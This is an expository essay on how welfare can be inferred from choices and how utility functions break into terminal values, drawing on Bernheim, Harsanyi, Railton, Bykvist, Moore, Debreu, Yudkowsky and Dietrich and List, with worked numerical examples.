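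The relation also gives a range for how much better off someone is in money terms. In 2016 Bernheim described a man with two football tickets. The lowest price he would accept for them varies between $50 and $60, depending on how the choice is framed, so having the tickets makes him between $50 and $60 better off. He gains if they cost him $40, but at $55 it is ambiguous whether he gains.

All this depends on treating the default as a frame. If "3 per cent by default" and "3 per cent by request" were different options, the employee's choices wouldn't conflict, but an employer couldn't learn much from them either. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature stays the same when somebody else makes the decision. If it does, as with a car's colour, it belongs to the option. The moment at which the driver chose the car would change, so it belongs to the frame.

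This rule leaves out any feelings people have about choosing. Norma, for example, would love to get all $10 as long as she hasn't asked for it. Bernheim defends the exclusion as the least problematic way to get usable guidance from choices. That is a practical reason for the rule, but it doesn't show that people lack such feelings.

### Why the ranking has no cycles

No ranking of the three fruits fits the choices of the shopper whose purchases of an apple, a pear and a fig formed a circle. The unambiguous choice relation avoids the circle, provided we also know what she would take if she could afford all three.

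Suppose she would take the apple from the full menu. Then she never picks the pear when there is an apple, or the fig when there is a pear, so the apple ranks above the pear and the pear above the fig. But she picks the fig when the choice is only between the fig and the apple, and the apple when all three are available, so the relation does not rank those two and the rankings no longer form a cycle.

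For the general proof, suppose x ranked above y, y above z, and z above x, and she had to choose from all three. She can't pick y when x is available, z when y is available, or x when z is available. So she picks nothing, which contradicts the assumption that she picks something from every menu. The same argument rules out longer circles.

Every finite menu therefore has at least one option that no other option ranks above, and nobody who follows the relation can return to where she started through a series of improvements. The relation isn't transitive, though, because the apple ranks above the pear and the pear above the fig, but the apple doesn't rank above the fig.

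Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no ranking can make more comparisons than this one without contradicting a choice. If a rival ranking places x above y and theirs doesn't, there is some menu and some frame in which she picks y when x is available, and the rival ranking implies that she should have picked something else.

### When the ranking is nearly empty

Because the relation respects every choice, one odd choice is enough to leave a pair of options unranked. If some frame can get her to pick 3 per cent over 6 and another can get her to pick 6 over 3, and the same is true of every other pair, the relation ranks nothing.

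This can happen even to people with a mild weakness of will. A person with present bias whose β is 0.95 multiplies the value of everything after today by 0.95. If she has to make a final choice now between a prize worth 25 today and one worth 100 in 30 days, she waits, because 0.95 × 100 = 95, which is more than 25.

But suppose that on each day she can also take a smaller prize at once instead of waiting. On day 29, she would take anything over 95 rather than wait for the 100. On day 28 she foresees this, so she would take anything over 0.95 × 95 = 90.25. If the daily prizes are always just large enough to tempt her, the same reasoning applies to each earlier day, and today she would take anything over 100 × 0.95³⁰, or about 21.5. So she takes the 25, although she could have had 100 by waiting.

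She picks the 100 in one arrangement and the 25 in the other, so the relation can't rank them. Bernheim and Rangel accept that, for people like her, their criterion may be useful for problems such as short-term procrastination but not for retirement saving.

The choice of frame sometimes matters less than it seems to. Bernheim reports a study of American workplace pensions that he carried out with two colleagues. Workers behaved as if changing their contribution from the default had an enormous cost, while most psychological explanations imply that the cost would look tiny in some other frame. Counting the cost in full or hardly at all made surprisingly little difference to the results on which default is best, because only workers who leave the default incur it, and they are mostly the ones who act as if it is low.

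### Leaving out choices made on a misunderstanding

An analyst who has good reason to discard some choices can reduce the conflicts among those that remain and so get a more complete ranking. In a 2016 article, Bernheim proposes a procedure for this, in which the analyst first decides which choices deserve deference and then applies the unambiguous choice relation only to those.

He illustrates the first step with two closed boxes, a red one containing apples and a yellow one containing pears. A woman who once looked inside now misremembers the pears as bananas, which she likes better than apples, so she picks the yellow box. Because she may also like pears better than apples, her choice is a mistake only if she would pick the red box after looking inside again. In that case, someone choosing for her should ignore what she picked and give her the red box.

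Bernheim's idea of a mistake is narrower than the one that includes weakness of will. He separates judgements about outcomes people care about for their own sake from judgements about the means to those outcomes, and in his sense people can misunderstand only the means. If a consumer knows what apples and pears are like and prefers pears, an economist who thinks the consumer should prefer apples merely disagrees with that preference.

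An experiment on compound interest that he ran with Sandro Ambuehl and Annamaria Lusardi shows how the procedure works. A $10 investment that grows by 6 per cent a day for 15 days is worth about the same as a promise of $24 in 15 days, because 10 × 1.06¹⁵ is 23.97. Suppose a man would pay up to $15 for the promise but only $12 for the investment. The two prices conflict, but that alone doesn't show which is wrong. If he then fails a test on compound interest, the analyst has a reason to discard the $12 and keep the $15. The analyst can then say that the man's misunderstanding could cost him up to $3.

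By this measure, a course on compound interest didn't make participants better off overall. They learned the material, but the course's motivational rhetoric, not their new knowledge, changed what they were willing to pay, and it did so indiscriminately.

The procedure can also assess a nudge, which is a change of frame meant to improve people's choices. In another of Bernheim's examples, a man who knows little about finance would save nothing if left alone, but 10 per cent of his income after seeing advertisements with happy pensioners on cruise ships. He would make either choice without much understanding. After a session with a neutral adviser, he would save 8 per cent, or 10 per cent if his only options were 0 and 10. The advertisements therefore make him better off, and this conclusion doesn't require anyone else to decide how much people ought to save.

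Information doesn't help when someone understands both options and still changes her mind, like the phone user whose plan on Sunday conflicts with what she does on Tuesday night. Bernheim and Rangel doubt that asking her which choice should count can settle the conflict. She would have to answer before the temptation arrives, and the dispute is about whether people judge well that far in advance.

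They make an exception for addiction. A system in the brain learns which sights and sounds predict a reward, and they cite evidence that addictive drugs make it exaggerate the connection. On this view, the smoker who sees the packs behind the kiosk window is choosing based on a faulty prediction, so an analyst should look instead at what she chooses for herself in advance, away from such cues. This makes her case more like the boxes than the phone, but it also makes the verdict depend on neuroscience that could turn out to be wrong.

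### What an informed person would prefer

If we discard a person's choice and she has never made a better one, we have no actual choice to use in its place. John Harsanyi used hypothetical preferences instead. In earlier work he distinguished manifest preferences from true ones, which *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* calls actual and informed preferences. A person's informed preferences are those she would have if she had all the relevant information and made full use of it. Harsanyi thinks that welfare economics and ethics should define a person's utility by her informed preferences.

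Harsanyi's simplest case is a man with pneumonia who asks for drug B because he believes it will cure him, when in fact B is useless and drug A is the best treatment. The man's actual preference is for B, but his informed preference is for A. In a milder case, a man who has drunk coffee every morning for years knows that he enjoys it, but not whether it is the best morning drink for him, because he has tried few others and may never have looked into the cost or the health effects. Harsanyi adds that this gap in knowledge rarely matters much, and that a fixed habit saves time.

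Drug addiction is a harder case because an addict may decide after careful reflection that he would be better off without the drug, and still take it whenever the urge comes. If he shows that he is serious, for example by seeking medical help, Harsanyi counts his decision as his informed preference and his drug-taking as weakness of will. But if he reflects just as carefully and decides to continue, then on this account continuing is best for him. Likewise, a health official may give the smoker at the kiosk facts, but may not overrule what she concludes from them.

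Harsanyi also excludes preferences he calls spurious, such as a man's compulsion to wash his hands dozens of times a day, or a taste that someone has talked herself into because it is fashionable. Both exclusions are hard to object to, but neither has much to do with information. The hand-washer may know all there is to know about germs. Harsanyi says the washing is obviously contrary to the man's true preferences, but does not explain how an observer could establish this if the man denied it.

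In 1979, Richard Brandt proposed a more exacting test that at least describes a procedure. He called a desire rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. But some compulsions might pass this test, and a harmless desire to eat sausages might fail it after enough vivid exposure to how they are made.

### The fully informed adviser

Full information can also make someone's wants a poor guide to her needs. A traveller who knew everything about Lisbon wouldn't want a guidebook, but the actual traveller, who has never been there, could use one. Peter Railton avoided this problem in 1986 by treating the informed self as an adviser. On his account, a person's good is what a fully informed and fully rational version of her would want her to want if that version were about to be in her position.

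Railton's example is Lonnie, who feels ill on a journey and longs for a glass of milk. He is dehydrated, though he doesn't know it, and milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids.

Comparing whole lives is much harder for the adviser than comparing drinks. To tell someone whether to become a nun or a touring musician, an adviser has to know what it is like to live each life. In 1994 David Sobel argued that no one could know this about every life. Part of what it is like to grow up in a closed religious community is not knowing the alternatives, so an adviser who has lived through the alternatives can't experience that life as its members do. If she forgets each life before starting the next and gets all the memories back at the end, she still has to judge the lives from a single point of view, and it is unclear which one.

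Connie Rosati raised a related objection in 1995. What people notice and appreciate depends on their characters. Someone who could appreciate the nun's life and the musician's equally well would have a different character from the young woman who has to choose between them. It is hard to see why the opinion of someone so different should settle what is good for the young woman.

Railton can reply that the adviser is choosing for the young woman, not for herself. She can recommend a life that suits the young woman's character rather than her own, just as a good travel agent can recommend a beach she would hate. This answers much of Rosati's worry about character, but the adviser still has to know what the life she recommends would be like.

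A weaker version of the theory could require the adviser to compare only the lives open to this person, two at a time, with the kind of knowledge people get from friends, novels and a few months' trial. Such an adviser could exist, but she could be wrong about whether convent life would be good for this person, which would be impossible if her advice were what makes a life good.

A better reply is to count one life as better than another for the young woman only if several equally well-informed versions of her would all recommend it. This is like the unambiguous choice relation, with advisers in place of frames. It withstands the objection that no vantage point takes in everything, but it leaves many lives unranked, perhaps including those in the convent and on the tour bus.

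### Before or after the change

The problem of vantage points gets worse when the choice itself changes the chooser's preferences. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist (2007) imagines a philosopher who can either teach in Oxford or become a folk fiddler in Sweden, and who will come to prefer whichever life he chooses. Bykvist also imagines someone wondering whether to marry who knows that she will prefer the single life if she marries and married life if she doesn't.

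Harsanyi's theory uses only a person's present preferences, so it compares the two lives by what the philosopher prefers before he chooses. It gives an answer whenever he has such a preference. But if he slightly prefers Oxford today and would love every day of a 40-year career as a fiddler, it seems strange that today's slight preference should determine which career is better for him.

Bykvist shows that the obvious principles lead to a contradiction. Suppose marriage would make a woman look more kindly on every life she could have had. The numbers give her attitude to each life, with positive numbers for lives she favours and 0 for indifference:

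| | Attitude to single life | Attitude to married life |
| --- | --- | --- |
| If she stays single | 0 | −2 |
| If she marries | 8 | 6 |

One plausible principle is that a life is good for her if and only if she would favour it while living it. On this principle, married life (6) is good for her and single life (0) is not, so single life can't be better. Another plausible principle is that if she would prefer one life to the other whichever she led, that life is better for her. She prefers single life in both rows, so this principle implies that single life is better, and the two principles can't both be true.

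More information doesn't remove the difficulty, because even a fully informed person's desires depend on her character, and marriage may change her character. The information helps only if she wants to marry on condition that she will still want to be married afterwards. Ideals don't have that condition, so someone who wants to be honest next year wants this even if she will have stopped caring about honesty by then.

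Bykvist answers that we should count how a person feels about a life while she is leading it and ignore how she would have felt about it from some other life. In the table, this means comparing the 6 with the 0 and leaving out the 8 and the −2.

This answer is attractive, but accepting it means giving up choice as the standard, even under ideal conditions. Whenever the woman chooses, she compares both lives from her perspective at that time, and Bykvist concludes that no such comparison determines which life is better for her.

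His answer also needs a way to compare attitudes across lives. In this table the signs are enough, but if she would favour single life with strength 4 and married life with strength 6, we would have to show that the two numbers are on the same scale. His answer also seems to recommend a drug that would make her love whatever happened to her. Bykvist considers only autonomous and authentic attitudes, which would exclude the drug, but it is harder to say whether a taste that grew slowly during a marriage is authentic.

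### The rational agent inside Joe

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object to searching for the preferences behind people's mistakes. In *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioural Welfare Economics*, DesRoches explains their objection with the example of Joe, a cafeteria customer who can afford either cake or fruit and tends to take the cake if the owner displays it prominently. Hausman supposed that Joe cares about his health and regrets his sugar binges, and inferred that he truly prefers fruit.

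Infante and his co-authors reply that Joe may also care about small pleasures and think that life should have room for spontaneity. He attends to the cake in the cafeteria and to his waistline later, in front of a mirror. To say that he truly prefers fruit, an economist has to show that he reasons badly in the cafeteria but not at the mirror. They see no scientific way to do this. They think economists who talk of true preferences are assuming that there is a rational agent with stable preferences inside Joe and that his psychology only interferes with it.

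They accept that some cases are easy. If shops sell the same product on different tariffs, it is reasonable to suppose that even customers who pick the more expensive tariff would like to pay less. The employees who overpaid for insurance are an example.

Bernheim largely agrees with them about psychology. He doubts that people have complete preferences, and thinks they weigh up the parts of their lives only when they have to choose or answer a question, with weights that can depend on the context. This is a reason to favour a relation that can leave options unranked. If Joe understands both options and picks cake in one display and fruit in another, Bernheim's method ranks neither above the other and needs no rational agent to decide between them. Harsanyi's theory is more vulnerable to this case, because it assumes that there is something Joe would prefer if he knew all the facts, and Joe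 may already know them and still choose differently in each display.

DesRoches defends true preferences by giving them a psychological basis. Joe may be committed to his health, meaning he cares about it steadily, feels good about it and would still endorse it on reflection. He can then choose an eating plan that fits this commitment. DesRoches uses the term "values-based preferences" for the preferences Joe expresses by following the plan.

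The best argument for judging by choice under better conditions comes from considering 100 lunches together. Each day, Joe would like cake that day and fruit on the other 99. If he acts on this every day, he eats cake 100 times. Yet at every moment, even when he is staring at the cake, he would rather have 100 lunches with fruit than 100 with cake. So he does badly by a standard he accepts both in the cafeteria and at the mirror, and nobody has to decide in which place he is rational.

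But that comparison doesn't show that Joe should always eat fruit. He might like 90 fruits and ten cakes best. DesRoches agrees that a healthy plan can include some cake, and that Joe may sometimes depart from his plan. Joe should give in to a craving only if it is so strong that he would be willing to give in to every craving as strong. That would let him have cake at a wedding without having it every Tuesday. But moving the cake to the front of the counter could make his craving stronger, so the display might still determine whether he passes the test.

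DesRoches doesn't claim that these preferences cover every choice. They apply to people who have such commitments, and many people have no settled view about everyday choices such as what to eat for lunch.

### Valuing opportunity instead

Sugden himself proposes that economists stop using preferences as the standard and instead value giving people more options. By this standard, a cafeteria that sells cake and fruit gives Joe more opportunity than a cafeteria that sells only fruit, whichever he takes and however often he changes his mind. Economists can defend markets on this basis without assuming that customers have consistent preferences.

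But Sugden's standard can't tell us whether the cake or the fruit is better for Joe, because it ranks menus rather than outcomes. Nor does it obviously rank a menu of cake and fruit against one of fruit and soup, since neither contains the other. It also counts an extra option as an improvement even for someone who would be better off without it, like the apple eater whose flatmate buys candy. Sugden can accept this because he isn't trying to measure well-being. He is better understood as addressing a different question than as repairing the choice-based account.

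### Which explains which

Suppose a fully informed woman would choose a life with close friends over a life without them. None of the repairs that rely on informed choice settles whether friendship is good for her because she would choose it, or whether its being good for her explains the choice.

Harsanyi gives the first answer, in reply to the philosopher Tim Scanlon, who gives the second. Scanlon says that people want things like friendship because they understand that these things are good for them. Harsanyi thinks this doesn't explain what makes them good. He argues that friendship is good because it satisfies some of the basic desires and needs that human beings share. Friendship would have no value in itself for creatures who didn't want company and couldn't enjoy it.

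The example is less decisive than it looks, because these creatures neither want friendship nor would enjoy it, and either fact could explain why it is worthless to them. Suppose instead that a hermit has never wanted company, but would be delighted with it if a neighbour moved in. Many people would say that friendship would be good for him even before he wanted it. Harsanyi could answer that the hermit would want company if he knew how much he would enjoy it. But then it is natural to say that he would want it because he would enjoy it, which is Scanlon's order of explanation.

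The man with pneumonia doesn't settle the matter either. Once he knows the facts, he prefers drug A because it will cure him, but this shows only that the drug is a good means to recovery. Harsanyi can say that recovery itself is good for the man because he wants to be well, and that no medical fact would motivate someone who had no such wants.

The conditions on informed choice give some support to Scanlon. Defenders of the theory require information, clear reasoning, and freedom from compulsion and self-deception. If they add each condition because it makes people better at recognising what is good for them, they already have an idea of what is good that doesn't come from choice. To avoid this, they need another reason for each condition. For example, they could say that the person would disown a choice made without it. That reason applies to the compulsive hand-washer who hates his washing,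 but not to one who defends it.

Bernheim has changed his account of why people's choices should guide us. With Rangel, he wrote that choices arguably do so "because they are choices, not because they reflect something else". In 2016 he instead defended deferring to people on the grounds that each person is the best judge of her own well-being and tries to benefit herself when she chooses. On that view her choices matter because they express her judgement, which makes them look more like evidence of what is good for her. DesRoches goes further and treats the satisfaction of Joe's values-based preferences only as evidence that he is better off.

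The two answers to the question of order have different implications for the employee whose savings follow the default. If a rate can be better for her only because she would choose it when informed, and her informed choices keep conflicting however much she learns, then neither 3 per cent nor 6 per cent is better for her. If her choices are only evidence of what is better for her, one of the rates may well be better, and a researcher could try to find out which by studying how people who saved at each rate fare in retirement.

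## Terminal values as terms in a utility function

If one savings rate would be better for the employee whether or not she would choose it, some feature of the life it leads to must make it better. The objector on LessWrong proposed treating such features as irreducible terms in a utility function. Yudkowsky's *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* contains a small model of a decision-maker that helps define this phrase precisely.

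Yudkowsky first tries to define terminal values in ordinary English, as things that are desirable whatever else they lead to, and finds that the definition fails. He wants to save his sister's life for its own sake, but he wouldn't save her if this would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth. By the English definition her life would then not be a terminal value, which is clearly wrong. His model avoids the problem by separating four things:

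- Outcomes: his sister, who has pneumonia, lives or dies.
- Actions: he gives her penicillin or he doesn't.
- A utility function: 1 if she lives and 0 if she dies.
- Conditional probabilities, which give the chance of each outcome after each action: she has a 0.9 chance of living with penicillin and a 0.3 chance without it.

The expected utilities are:

EU(penicillin) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

EU(no penicillin) = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3

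So he gives her the penicillin. Penicillin doesn't appear in the utility function. If he came to believe that it causes pneumonia and that going without it is the cure, the two probabilities might swap and he would withhold it, but the utilities would still be 1 and 0.

The black hole case is no longer a problem, because an outcome in this model is a whole future. "She recovers and the Earth survives" and "she recovers and a black hole swallows the Earth" are different outcomes, and he can give the second a far lower utility. Her recovery can count in favour of both futures and still matter less than the Earth's survival.

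The simplest version of the model has no instrumental values, because actions lead straight to outcomes. They appear once we add the steps in between. If some state B nearly always leads to C, a planner who wants C can save effort by working out how to reach B. This shortcut works only when reaching B does lead to C. Someone who wants to drive to the supermarket normally has to get into the car, but she wouldn't tear off the door with a steam shovel to get in, because the damaged car might not get her there.

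The model also distinguishes the utility of outcomes from the expected utility of actions. Yudkowsky uses the distinction against a philosopher who claims that a mother helps her son only because believing that he is well makes her happy. But she might die pushing him out of the path of a truck. If the philosopher replies that she did it because the decision felt important to her, he has changed the subject from her utilities to her expected utilities. The model's decision-maker always takes the action with the highest expected utility, so we can't infer from this whether the mother ranks futures by her son's survival or by her own feelings.

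The donors who argued about risk could have used the same distinction. If an outcome is just a number of lives saved, certainty is a property of the donation, not the outcome, so a liking for certainty can't be a term in the utility function. It could be one only if outcomes also included something like the donor's anxiety while she waits for the result.

The examples below use "utility" in the objector's narrower sense, to mean the agent's own well-being. In either sense, a utility function assigns a number to a whole outcome, so the function has no terms until someone breaks it into parts.

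### A test for irreducible terms

Suppose a woman's well-being depends on her health and her company, each scored from 0 to 10:

U = 3 × health + 2 × company

Her health is 4 and her company is 3, so her well-being is (3 × 4) + (2 × 3) = 18. Then she inherits some money and spends it on physiotherapy and train tickets to see her friends. Both scores rise to 5, and her well-being rises to (3 × 5) + (2 × 5) = 25.

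We can test whether money is an irreducible term by varying only the money and holding every other feature fixed. If she leaves the inheritance in a drawer and her health and company stay at 4 and 3, her well-being stays at 18. Money changes her well-being only when health or company changes too, so it is reducible to them. Health is irreducible by this test, because a rise from 4 to 5 adds 3 points even if her company and money stay the same.

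The test compares imagined lives, so it doesn't matter that the features usually change together. An illness might lower her health by 2 and also keep her friends away, lowering her company by 1. Her well-being would then fall by 8 points, 6 directly from the loss of health and 2 from the loss of company.

We also have to vary the feature against more than one background. Food might make no difference to someone while she is unconscious but a great difference once she wakes up. A feature is reducible only if varying it alone never changes the value.

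The test organises our judgements about value but can't replace them. A hedonist would add pleasure to the list and say that health and company matter only because of the pleasure they bring. If the hedonist is right, varying health while holding pleasure fixed makes the woman's life no better or worse, and health is reducible just as money is. To find out, we have to judge whether a healthier life with the same pleasure would be better for her. Yudkowsky thinks such judgements are hard even about our own values. Someone who wants to ban guns to reduce crime may take a moment to realise that she wants less crime for the sake of people's lives and happiness. Her opponent may not know whether they value freedom for itself or for what it leads to.

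### When value is a sum

In the woman's utility function, an extra point of health adds 3 however much company she has. Not every ranking of lives can be represented by adding separate terms like this, and Debreu (1959) studied which ones can in *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory*. The main condition is that when lives differ only in some features, the levels of the other features don't affect how someone ranks them. For example, if giving up a point of health for a point of company would benefit the woman when she has a job but not when she is unemployed, no sum of separate terms for health, company and work can represent the ranking.

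A sum of separate terms, one for each feature, can represent the ranking if at least three features matter, the ranking has no sudden jumps, and every group of features meets this condition. The terms are unique, except that we can choose their zero points and one common unit.

With only two features, the condition isn't enough. Suppose well-being is health plus company plus the smaller of the two, because a balanced life has a value of its own. More health is then always better, and so is more company. Now compare these lives:

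| Health | Company | Well-being |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 10 | 12 |
| 4 | 4 | 12 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 |

If some sum f(health) + g(company) gave the same ranking, the first two pairs of rows would imply:

f(0) + g(4) = f(1) + g(2)

f(1) + g(10) = f(4) + g(4)

Adding these and cancelling the terms that appear on both sides gives f(0) + g(10) = f(4) + g(2). The last two lives would therefore be equally good, but one scores 10 and the other 8. No sum can produce this ranking, whatever scales we use for health and company.

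Sometimes a function that doesn't look like a sum can become one. Suppose U = health × company, with both scores above zero. A life with health 4 and company 1 is exactly as good as one with 2 of each, since both products are 4, and a life with health 2 and company 3 is better, at 6. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log(health × company) = log(health) + log(company)

With logarithms to base 2, the three lives score 2, 2 and about 2.58. The order is the same, as it would be for any other lives, because a larger number always has a larger logarithm.

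Replacing the product with the sum of logarithms can change the woman's preferences when the options include gambles. Suppose a coin toss would give her 4 of both health and company on heads and 1 of both on tails. If the product gives her von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, the toss is worth 0.5 × 16 + 0.5 × 1 = 8.5, so she prefers it to the certain life worth 6. If the sum of logarithms gives her utilities, the toss is worth only 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2, so she prefers the certain life, which is worth 2.58. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem allows us to change only the zero point and the unit of her utilities, so we can't replace them with their logarithms.

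Debreu used the same geometrical result to study choices among gambles and rankings of options with independent features. *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs* (Raiffa and Keeney, 1975) developed methods for people whose objectives conflict, including conditions for utility functions that are sums and for those that involve products. A sum works for gambles only if the woman cares only about the chances for each feature separately. Suppose a second coin toss gives her health 4 and company 1 on heads, and health 1 and company 4 on tails. In both this toss and her original one, each feature is equally likely to be 4 or 1, so any sum of separate terms gives the two tosses the same expected utility. The product gives the original toss 8.5 and the second 4, because it matters to her whether good health and good company come together.

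Even if she prefers the toss worth 8.5, her well-being needn't be a product. Her choices also reflect her attitude to risk, as with the coffee and tea, so her well-being might be the sum of the logarithms and she might like gambling.

### Wholes and their parts

In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore argued that the value of a whole may be more or less than the sum of the values of its parts. He called such a whole organic. His example is the awareness of a beautiful object. The object has little or no value if nobody is aware of it, and awareness alone doesn't have much value either, since people are aware of plenty of dull things. But being aware of something beautiful is very valuable.

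The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) gives a formula for the value of a combination. If two parts have values a and b by themselves, and their combination has a further value c as a whole, the total is a + b + c. Moore was writing about what is good in the world, not what is good for a particular person, but the arithmetic also works for well-being. In the function that rewards balance, a life with health 4 and company 4 has a = 4, b = 4 and c = 4. If well-being is instead health times company, either one without the other is worth nothing, so for the same life a and b are 0 and c is 16.

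Moore's view makes it harder to say what a terminal value is. If well-being is the product of health and company, and the woman's health is 4, each extra point of company adds 4 to her well-being, so company passes the test of irreducibility. Moore would deny that company has any value of its own, because he thinks a part is worth the same inside a valuable whole as outside it. He says that thinking otherwise is like concluding that each of two stones is two because together they are two.

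Company still differs from money in this case. Once the woman's money has paid for her treatment and train tickets, she could lose the rest without losing anything that made her life good, but losing her company would take away part of what made it good. A feature can therefore affect well-being directly without being good by itself, in which case the combination it belongs to has terminal value.

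The same question arises about time. Heathwood (2013), in *Organic Unities*, asks how the value of a life is related to the value of its days. The simplest answer is to add up the values of the days. But someone who thinks that three days worth 2, 5 and 8 are better in that order than in reverse needs to add a term for the order.

Where to put the extra value is a further problem. Moore thought it is good that wicked people are punished. Suppose a man's wickedness is worth −6, his pain is worth −4, and their combination is worth a further 7 as a whole. The total is −3, which is better than the −6 of leaving him unpunished. We could instead say that pain is worth 3 when a person deserves it, with no extra value for the combination. This also gives −6 + 3 = −3, and we can always match Moore's totals this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy favors Moore's version here, because we should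 feel some sorrow at the man's pain even if he deserves it. That may be right, but it concerns how we should feel, and both versions rank the outcomes in the same order.

Some philosophers doubt that organic wholes exist. *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* disputes a standard example, Schadenfreude, which is pleasure at someone else's misfortune. One general way to resist Moore's principle is to describe the parts more finely. If pleasure at a neighbour's broken leg is different from pleasure at good news, and worse, we can give it a lower value and go back to adding up the values of the parts. But with fine enough descriptions we can turn any function into a sum, for example by counting "health times company" as a single feature.

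### The same function with different terms

Even a plain sum can have more than one set of terms. Let a be the woman's total score, health + company, and let b be her lead in health, health − company. Then:

2.5a + 0.5b = 2.5 × (health + company) + 0.5 × (health − company) = 3 × health + 2 × company

With health 4 and company 3, a is 7 and b is 1, so her well-being is 17.5 + 0.5 = 18, as before. On this description, her terminal values are a high total of health and company, and having more health than company.

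These terms also pass the test of irreducibility. If we raise her lead from 1 to 3 while holding her total at 7, her health becomes 5, her company becomes 2, and her well-being rises from 18 to 19. The test works only for a list of features that can vary separately. We can't apply it to a list of all four features, because nobody can change her health while holding her company, her total and her lead fixed.

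More data about the woman won't settle which terms are hers, because the two formulas give the same number to every possible life and so the same expected utility to every gamble. Debreu's result doesn't help either, because its terms are unique once we have chosen the features, and the dispute here is about which features to choose.

### Looking for the simplest terms

The objector's rule for such cases was to use the simplest breakdown. Both formulas have two terms and two weights, so which is simpler depends on which features we treat as basic. If we start from health and company, we have to define a as health + company and b as health − company. Someone who had grown up thinking in terms of a and b would have to define health as (a + b) ÷ 2 and company as (a − b) ÷ 2. To her, "3 × health + 2 × company" would look like a roundabout way of writing 2.5a + 0.5b.

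Any utility function can be written with a single term, so counting terms alone doesn't show which function is simpler. For example, if U = 3 × health + 2 × company, we can define w as 3 × health + 2 × company and write U = w. But w is then just another name for well-being, so the equation doesn't explain what well-being depends on. Hedonists also propose a single term, enjoyment, but their claim has content because we can usually tell whether someone is enjoying herself without first working out how well her life is going.

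The proposal would be better if we also considered how simply each vocabulary describes causes. Suppose flu lowers the woman's health by 2 points and leaves her company unchanged. In the other vocabulary, her total and her lead both fall by 2. If a friend moves away and her company falls by 2, her total falls by 2 but her lead rises by 2. Ordinary events tend to change either health or company, but almost every event changes both the total and the lead. Health and company therefore give a much simpler account of her utility function and the causes that Yudkowsky's model keeps in its probabilities, taken together.

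This is a good reason to prefer them to a and b, but the features that are useful for tracing causes may not be the ones that matter. A doctor could predict the woman's future more accurately by replacing "health" with separate scores for her heart, lungs and joints, but that wouldn't mean she has a separate terminal value for each one.

Simplicity is also a poor guide when we don't yet know the function. Henry Sidgwick argued that only pleasure is good, partly because a theory with several ultimate goods has no definite way to weigh them against each other. Moore thought it obvious that there are many kinds of good and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, replied that philosophers shouldn't seek unity and system "at the expense of truth". The objector can accept Moore's reply and use simplicity only to choose between descriptions of the same values, but nobody has the woman's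 true utility function to describe. Simplicity also can't separate a person's values from her mistakes when all we have is her behaviour.

### Imagining things on their own

In "The Ideal," the last chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore tests whether a thing is good in itself by asking whether we would judge it good if nothing else existed. A universe that contained only money would be worthless, so money is only a means.

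The method is also meant to catch the subtler error of assuming that if one part of a valuable whole is worthless by itself, the other parts must account for all the value. Perhaps no enjoyment would be good without the pleasure in it, and a hedonist might conclude from this that all its value comes from the pleasure. Moore asks us to imagine that amount of pleasure existing alone and compare it with the whole enjoyment. If the enjoyment seems much better, or much worse, then its value doesn't come from the pleasure alone.

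This gives us a reason to reject b as a terminal value, because health can't exceed company without some level of each. But health also requires a living body, and company requires people. If we allow those into the imagined world, we need a rule for what else to allow, and choosing that rule is much like choosing which features to treat as basic.

The isolation method can also give a different result from the test of irreducibility, which holds the rest of a person's life fixed. If well-being is health multiplied by company, company has no value in isolation but makes a large difference to a healthy person's well-being. The test of irreducibility is the better guide to what affects well-being, because policies and choices change features of lives that already contain other things. Moore's isolation method is better suited to his question of what has value by itself.

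Moore's answers changed over time. Early in *Principia Ethica* he argued that a beautiful world without any minds in it would be better than an ugly one. Later in the same book he wrote that beauty on its own has little value and perhaps none. By his *Ethics* of 1912, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he implicitly held that it has none. He was more confident about the greatest goods, which he names in the chapter "The Ideal" as the pleasures of human company and the enjoyment of beautiful objects. He says this answer is so obvious that it may seem a platitude. Many people would agree with him, but they would hardly need his method to reach that conclusion.

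### What motivates the agent

Another possibility is to let the agent's own psychology fix the terms. Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, hold that a person's preferences depend on her motivating reasons, which are claims about an option that can affect how she ranks it, such as "health care is available to everyone". They make two assumptions:

- If the same motivating reasons are true of two options, she is indifferent between them.
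- If a new reason begins to motivate her but is true of neither option, her preference between them doesn't change. If she starts to care whether there is Bordeaux at dinner, for example, this won't change how she ranks two dinners without wine.

They prove that these assumptions hold if and only if a single ranking of combinations of reasons generates all her preferences, even when the reasons that motivate her change. They call this ranking a weighing relation.

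In one of their examples, the reasons are that health care is available to everyone and that it is cheap for the agent. Availability has a weight of 2 and cheapness a weight of 1, and she prefers the option with the higher total:

| Health care | Both reasons motivate her | Only cheapness motivates her |
| --- | --- | --- |
| For everyone, cheap for her | 3 | 1 |
| For everyone, not cheap for her | 2 | 0 |
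| Not for everyone, cheap for her | 1 | 1 |
| Not for everyone, not cheap for her | 0 | 0 |

When a person stops thinking about others, her preferences change but the weights on her reasons stay the same. Adding up weights is only a special case of the theory. In general, the weighing relation ranks whole combinations of reasons, so a reason can count in favour of an option in one combination and against it in another.

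This approach can distinguish between sets of terms that fit the woman's present preferences equally well, because her preferences would change differently if she stopped caring about one of the terms. Dietrich and List's reasons are either true or false of an option, but suppose we extend the idea to amounts and her preferences match her well-being. If health and company motivate her and she stops caring about company, she will rank lives by 3 × health and won't give up any health for more company. If her total and her lead motivate her and she stops caring about the lead, she will rank lives by 2.5a, so a point of company will be worth as much to her as a point of health.

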